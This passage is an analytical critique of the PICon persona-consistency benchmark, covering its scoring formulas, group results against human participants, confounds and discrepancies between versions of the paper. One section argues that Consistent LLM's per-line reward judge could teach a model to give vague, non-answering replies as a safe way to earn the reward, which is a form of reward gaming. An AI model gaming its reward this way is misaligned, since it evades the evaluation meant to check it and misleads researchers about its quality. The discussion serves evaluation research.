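which is 0.44 for three claims and 0.89 for thirty. If three of the thirty failed, the bound would be 0.74, still well above that of the persona with three perfect claims. Dana, with three of four claims unrefuted, would get 0.30.

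PICon may once have used the Wilson bound. The sample output on PICon's *Demo* page labels the external score "external_wilson", although the same page defines it as a harmonic mean, and the sample output of the released package calls it "external_ec". The Wilson bound lowers a score when there is little evidence, and this effect fades as claims accumulate, so a reticent persona could make up for its silence in a longer session, whereas coverage lowers the score for reticence however long the session lasts.

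The bound also assumes that claims are independent, but a persona that invents a university will probably get several facts about it wrong. Still, some allowance for sample size is necessary. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) advises against interpreting error rates from fewer than fifty accepted answers. A human participant in PICon has about 26 turns with searchable claims, and a Twin-2K-500 persona has about eight, so individual rates are very rough.

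#### Counting facts

Another option is to count only supported claims, so that false and undecided claims add nothing. Dana would score two. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports such a count instead of VeriScore's recall, which divides the number of supported claims by the median number of claims that models produce on the dataset. That median depends on which models are compared, and Amatya and colleagues found that changing them could move a combined score by more than 0.1 for identical answers. A raw count avoids this problem, but it favours talkative personas and rises with every supported claim about a city or country, however trivial.

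*Beyond Precision* (2026) measures completeness by checking an answer against a list of facts it should contain, taken from documents retrieved for the question. No documents describe Dana's life, but researchers could list what any chemistry teacher should be able to name, such as her school, her university and the street she works on, and count how many she supplies. Extra place names would then not add to the count. For the public figures on Character.ai, researchers could take the list from real documents.

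#### Matching coverage

In their work on abstention, Zhang and colleagues compare error rates only at equal coverage, which they can set by adjusting how confident a model must be before it answers. A persona has no such setting, but researchers could randomly sample turns from the Character.ai sessions to lower coverage to 0.51. This would leave p at about 0.79 on average, and the personas would score 0.62 against 0.66 for people.

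They could also keep asking until every participant had given, say, 25 answers with a searchable claim. At the published rates, that would take about 38 questions for a Character.ai persona, 49 for a person and 156 for a Twin-2K-500 persona, and probably more as participants ran out of new things to name. The error rates would then be based on similar amounts of evidence, and the number of questions needed would measure coverage.

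The table compares the single-number scores for people and the Character.ai personas, again using group averages.

| Score | People | Character.ai |
|---|---|---|
| EC as published | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| EC at equal coverage (0.51) | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Coverage limited to claims that survive, 2pc/(1 + c) | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Harmonic mean with three-quarters of the weight on p | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| One point lost for each refuted turn | 0.46 | 0.38 |

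Only the published score puts the Character.ai personas first, and some of the other gaps are small enough that they could be due to chance. Because the ranking depends so heavily on the formula, p and c are more informative separately than in any combined score, provided that the number of claims behind p is also reported. Amatya and colleagues similarly ask that tests of factuality report claim counts and abstention rates next to every score.

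## Results from persona agents and human participants

Kim and colleagues used PICon to interview 80 personas and 63 people. The people had the highest combined score, but their lead depends on how much they said. When only errors are counted, three of the persona groups did better than the people.

### The eight groups

Each group has ten personas because the smallest collection, DeepPersona, had only ten to offer.

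| Group | How the model gets its identity | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Character.ai | Commercial characters imitating real public figures | Undisclosed |
| OpenCharacter | Fine-tuning on synthetic characters | Llama 3 8B |
| Consistent LLM | Life story in the prompt, plus reinforcement learning | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Twin-2K-500 | Real people's survey answers in the prompt | Gemini 3 Flash |
| DeepPersona | Detailed synthetic profile in the prompt | Gemini 3 Flash |
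| Descriptive Persona | Profile written by a language model, in the prompt | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Nemotron | Synthetic profile from Nvidia's datasets, in the prompt | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Human Simulacra | Passages retrieved from a life story | Gemini 3 Flash |

Only the ten opening questions were the same for everyone, so no two interviews were identical. The human participants typed their answers into a web page that showed one question at a time.

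### The combined score

Kim and colleagues plot the scores for internal consistency (IC), external consistency (EC) and retest consistency (RC) on three axes that meet at equal angles. They join the three points and use the area of the triangle, relative to the largest possible one, as the combined score. By geometry, that area is

(IC · EC + EC · RC + RC · IC) / 3

The table gives the scores for seven groups from the first version of the paper. The areas are calculated from the group averages, so they may differ slightly from the published areas. The last column replaces IC with the non-contradiction rate and EC with the non-refutation rate, which removes any penalty for saying little.

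| Group | IC | EC | RC | Area | Area from errors alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Descriptive Persona | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Human Simulacra | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| DeepPersona | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Character.ai | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Twin-2K-500 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
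| Consistent LLM | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.41 |
| OpenCharacter | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

The revised version adds Nemotron, which also did not match people overall. It probably contradicts itself less often than they do, since five of the eight groups in the revision have a higher non-contradiction rate than people, up from four of seven in the original.

The area exaggerates differences because it multiplies scores, so halving all three scores would cut the area to a quarter. Descriptive Persona's three scores average 0.77 and people's average 0.83, a ratio of 92%, but the ratio of the areas is 84%.

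The last column changes the conclusion more than any detail of the geometry does. Descriptive Persona and Twin-2K-500 have lower error rates than people on all three measures, and DeepPersona's are about the same as people's. People lead the published ranking because they answered 86% of the questions and included something that could be looked up in 51% of their answers. That is a real advantage in a research participant, but it doesn't show that false identities collapse under questioning, as the interrogation analogy suggests. Most of the personas running on Gemini 3 Flash said little instead of collapsing. A persona that says less has fewer chances to be wrong, so the last column favors the groups that said less, and neither ranking settles which group is more consistent.

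### How the groups failed

The Character.ai personas gave plenty of names but were often wrong. Their non-contradiction rate of 0.79 means about ten conflicting answers per session, compared with three for a person. They gave matching answers to fewer than half of the repeated questions. This low retest score is especially surprising for this group because the model imitates public figures whose year of birth and occupation are on Wikipedia. The personas also gave substantive answers to 66% of the questions, a smaller share than people did. Their EC is the highest of all only because their coverage outweighs their errors.

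OpenCharacter and Consistent LLM mostly failed to answer the questions. Their replies were often irrelevant, and only about six of OpenCharacter's fifty answers and about ten of Consistent LLM's had any substance. Consistent LLM rarely contradicted itself, but OpenCharacter's non-contradiction rate was 0.54, so nearly half of its answers after the first substantive one conflicted with something earlier. Unless almost all of its substantive answers came near the end of the session, it had far more conflicts than substantive answers, so the judge must have found many of the conflicts in replies that it also counted as non-answers. A reply can ignore the question and still contradict an earlier answer, for example by mentioning a new home town.

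OpenCharacter's external score is based on very little data. Its non-refutation rate averaged 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.49, about the same as if seven personas had scored 1 and three had scored 0.

The Twin-2K-500 personas were accurate but said little, and their combined score was lower than that of the Character.ai personas, which contradicted themselves about ten times as often. A researcher who wants to predict survey responses would surely prefer the Twin-2K-500 personas.

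Kim and colleagues also give an example of a plain contradiction, in which a persona introduces itself as a retired school librarian and later says that it works at an elementary school in Meridian, Mississippi. The two statements are hard to reconcile even on a charitable reading, although real people sometimes return to work after retiring.

### What the developers of the fine-tuned models had measured

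OpenCharacter and Consistent LLM had both done well in their developers' own tests. Kim and colleagues treat this as evidence that earlier tests were too easy. Those tests were certainly different from theirs, but not necessarily easier.

In *OpenCharacter* (2025), Xiaoyang Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and tested it on PersonaGym's questions, with GPT-4o grading the answers. They report that their best model performed comparably to GPT-4o models in role-playing dialogue. PersonaGym's questions don't build on each other, so the model never had to use an earlier answer or handle a transcript of fifty exchanges.

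Session length alone may explain much of the gap. Llama 3 8B can take in about 8,000 tokens (roughly 6,000 words), including its profile. If each answer in a PICon session runs to 150 words, sixty answers exceed that limit, even without the questions. By the time the opening questions were repeated, the model might have lost its early answers or its instructions. Its retest scores fit this explanation, since it did much better in a fresh session than at the end of a long one. Kim and colleagues could check this by reporting how many tokens Llama's sessions contained.

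It is also unclear which model Kim and colleagues tested. *OpenCharacter* announces the release of the synthetic characters and the training dialogues. The PICon software downloads the characters but tells users to supply their own "OpenCharacter-compatible" model. If Kim and colleagues trained their own copy, some of the faults they found may come from that copy rather than the original.

For Consistent LLM, Abdulhai and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to raise its prompt-to-line score, the share of lines that fit the profile. Training raised the score by 58.5% in open conversation, 20.6% for simulated students and 37.6% for simulated patients. In a small evaluation of ten dialogues, human raters also found that the model had improved.

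The judge that produced the training reward scored each line without the rest of the conversation. It checked whether the line contradicted the profile, not whether it answered the question. A sample conversation printed by Abdulhai and colleagues illustrates the result. In the profile, Ethan grew up in Wisconsin and works for a brewery there. The simulated Ethan says he comes from the Pacific Northwest and works for a search-and-rescue charity, and the judge flags the line. Two replies later, he says he has been with the charity for over five years. The judge passes this line because a man with Ethan's interests might well say it.

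PICon would have missed Ethan's error too, because it never sees the profile.

In another sample, a simulated woman from West Virginia answers her partner with general remarks about the beauty of nature. The judge approves her replies until she copies her partner's sentence about the parks of Duluth, a city in Minnesota. A model trained on this kind of reward could easily learn to give vague answers to any question, because they are a safe way to earn it. The training conversations also asked for replies of less than two sentences and had both speakers share stories to find something in common, which is very different from being pressed for a manager's name and then the office address.

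The two sets of results are compatible because the trained model seldom contradicts its profile or itself but often fails to answer the question. Neither the reward nor the published score would have shown this failure.

### One topic at a time, and longer sessions

A normal session covers several parts of a persona's life, but Kim and colleagues also questioned eight personas closely on single topics, using three topics in all. Some stopped giving details. Others made up details that weren't in their profiles and then contradicted those details.

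IC can give nearly the same score to personas that fail in different ways. A persona that declines twenty of fifty questions and never contradicts itself gets 0.75. One that answers everything, with twenty answers that conflict with earlier ones, gets 0.74. For most purposes the first is much better, because a researcher can spot a missing answer more easily than a false one. Developers would also fix them differently, by giving the first a longer profile and the second a better way to keep track of what it has said.

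Eight personas are too few to estimate how common each reaction is. The experiment is more useful for explaining the main results, in which four of the original seven groups had high non-contradiction rates and low cooperativeness.

Session length mattered less. As sessions grew longer, internal consistency fell slightly, as did retest scores in most cases, and the ranking of the groups stayed largely the same. Kim and colleagues chose fifty questions partly because a person needs 40 to 60 minutes to answer them. Their software asks only thirty by default, so anyone comparing a new persona with the published scores has to raise that setting to fifty.

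### Whether prompting beats fine-tuning

The three groups with the largest areas in the first version all get their identity from a prompt or from retrieval, and the two with the smallest are fine-tuned. On their project page, Kim and colleagues conclude that prompting and retrieval currently offer "more reliable consistency than specialized fine-tuning". In the paper, they make the weaker claim that fine-tuning does not necessarily lead to robust consistency.

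The data support only the careful version of the claim. All the prompted groups ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model from late 2025, while both fine-tuned groups ran on eight-billion-parameter models from 2024. A large gap between those models would be likely even without personas, because the smaller ones are worse at following long conversations. Kim and colleagues used one model for all the prompted groups so that those groups could be compared with each other. That works, but it can't separate the effect of the method from that of the model.

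The profiles probably did not cause the gap. For open conversation, Abdulhai and colleagues took their life stories from the same 2025 study by Ang Li and colleagues that supplied Descriptive Persona. If PICon used those stories for Consistent LLM, similar profiles produced an area of 0.57 on one model and 0.06 on the other.

The content of the prompt also matters a lot. Twin-2K-500 and Descriptive Persona are both prompted groups on the same model, but Twin-2K-500 has about half the area. Neither fine-tuned model was trained for long interrogations, so they are a poor sample of what fine-tuning could do.

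When researchers have compared fine-tuning with prompting on the same model, fine-tuning has worked better. Abdulhai and colleagues found this for prompt-to-line consistency, comparing their fine-tuned model with an untrained one that had the same profiles in its prompt. *Open Character Training* (2025) trained three open models to adopt 11 characters and found the trained characters more robust than ones created by prompting or by adjusting the model's internal activations. However, those characters are personalities for AI assistants, and a model can learn to be reliably sarcastic without giving consistent answers about biographical facts, such as where its persona went to school.

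For about $30 at PICon's prices, researchers could run a proper test by giving the same ten life stories and instructions to Consistent LLM, the untrained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 3 Flash. The first two differ only in training, and the last two only in the model. I expect the model to account for most of the gap.

### Ten personas and one family of models

With only ten personas in a group, the averages are rough. Human Simulacra has the highest internal consistency (IC) of any persona group at 0.79, with a standard deviation of 0.13, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.70 to 0.88. Descriptive Persona (0.73) and DeepPersona (0.72) fall within that interval, so the order of these three groups means little. People scored 0.90, which is above the interval, so their lead is probably real.

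People scored 0.66 on external consistency, lower than Character.ai. They were not clearly ahead of the next two groups, Human Simulacra and Descriptive Persona, because the intervals for both (0.54 to 0.72 and 0.49 to 0.69) include the human score.

Kim and colleagues added a bootstrap check in the revised version. A bootstrap recalculates the scores on new samples drawn from the existing data, to see how much the scores depend on which cases happened to be included. The check covers six groups and uses three resamples, while a thousand or more is usual. Three resamples can reveal a very unstable score but are too few to give a confidence interval.

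The ten personas in each group share a model and a profile format, so testing a hundred twins would measure this combination more precisely but would not show how twins behave on another model. Similarly, only the Character.ai group imitates public figures, so its errors and its many checkable names could come from the service's model, the choice of famous people, or both. Testing ten invented personas on Character.ai, or ten public figures played by Gemini, would separate these explanations.

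The judge may also have favored the personas. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the answers of personas that ran on Gemini 3 Flash, and models from one family may overrate the plausibility of each other's statements. The run with open models gives some reassurance, because the pattern of scores held when models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family filled all three roles. Those models did somewhat worse in the selection tests than the ones they replaced. The Qwen extractor had an F1 of 0.72 against 0.77, and the Qwen judge had an agreement score of 0.792 against 0.829.

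### The 63 people

Kim and colleagues recruited people through referrals from other participants, in five waves over two weeks. They avoided crowdsourcing sites because workers there might have used AI to write their answers. This precaution was sensible in a study that compares people with AI, but it produced a narrow sample. Most participants were between their twenties and forties, and South Koreans were overrepresented.

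Recruitment stopped once the average scores had settled. A few more participants of the same kind would not have changed the averages much, but retired people or manual workers might score differently. Age in particular could matter, because a 25-year-old has a shorter career to describe and more recent memories of it. Participants who wrote in English as a second language may also have given shorter answers than they would have in their first language, which would lower their coverage and make it easier for personas to match them.

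People also had a simpler task, because they answered as themselves while every persona played somebody else. This comparison is right for a simulated survey participant, which is meant to replace a person answering as themselves. But the alternative to a simulated patient is an actor working from a page of case notes. An actor questioned for an hour about the patient's manager, church and commute would also have to improvise, and would surely contradict themselves at times, so we can't assume that actors would score 0.90.

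Adding actors would also show whether the short profiles or the models cause the personas' silences and contradictions, which the present design leaves open. The profiles are to blame if people who play a role from a short profile go quiet or contradict themselves as often as the personas do, and the models are to blame if people do much better. Thirty actors at the same $30 fee would cost $900.

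### Figures that changed

Several scores differ between versions of the paper, and some differ within the first version. Its main text gives Character.ai an IC of 0.71, but its appendix gives 0.77. If the component scores are right, 0.77 must be wrong, because an average of harmonic means is never higher than the harmonic mean of the averages, which is 0.72 here. The appendix also lists an EC of 0.38 for Human Simulacra and 0.03 for OpenCharacter, while the main text lists 0.63 and 0.15. The results table above uses the main text's figures because they fit their components. The top three groups are the same with either set of figures, but in a different order.

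DeepPersona's EC fell from 0.54 in the first version to 0.43 in the revision, and its RC fell from 0.92 to 0.89. Its non-refutation rate rose slightly, so the fall in EC must come from coverage, which probably dropped from 0.40 to around 0.3. If its IC stayed the same, its area fell from 0.52 to 0.44. DeepPersona's collection had only ten personas, so a different sample is unlikely to explain the change. Either the procedure changed or a second run of the same interviews gave a noticeably different result. The 0.11 drop in EC is larger than many of the differences between groups. Repeating the whole test on the same personas would show how much of the drop is noise.

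The revised paper defines EC as a harmonic mean in the main text but also mentions the Wilson lower bound in an appendix. The published scores fit the harmonic mean. Consistent LLM has a non-refutation rate of 1.00 and a coverage of 0.18, and their harmonic mean is 0.31, close to the published 0.30. Replacing the non-refutation rate with a Wilson lower bound based on its roughly three checked turns would give about 0.26.

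### Cost and newer models

Testing one persona cost between $0.38 and $1.27 in the first version and between $0.54 and $1.59 in the revision. The three cheapest groups in the first version had the lowest coverage, presumably because PICon had few claims to search for. Sessions took from 13 minutes for Consistent LLM to about three hours for Human Simulacra. Running open models on the researchers' own computers lowered the cost to between $0.18 and $0.98, not counting the computers themselves. Nearly all of that was for web searches. Most sessions took longer with this setup.

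The human participants received $1,890 in total, while the first seventy personas cost about $60 to test. Since the human scores already exist, a developer can test a new persona for around a dollar.

Newer models have replaced those in the study. The published scores describe particular profiles on particular models at the start of 2026, and are of little help in predicting how a current model would do with the same profiles. A stronger model might keep its invented details consistent more often. But it might also decline more questions if its developer has trained it not to make things up, and PICon would then give it a lower score.

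Since April 2026, the software from Kim and colleagues has turned off the persona's reasoning by default to keep replies direct. Reasoning is the text that many models generate before they answer. A model that could first review its earlier answers might contradict itself less, so anyone who runs the test on a newer model should check this setting. Running each persona with reasoning on and off would measure the effect.
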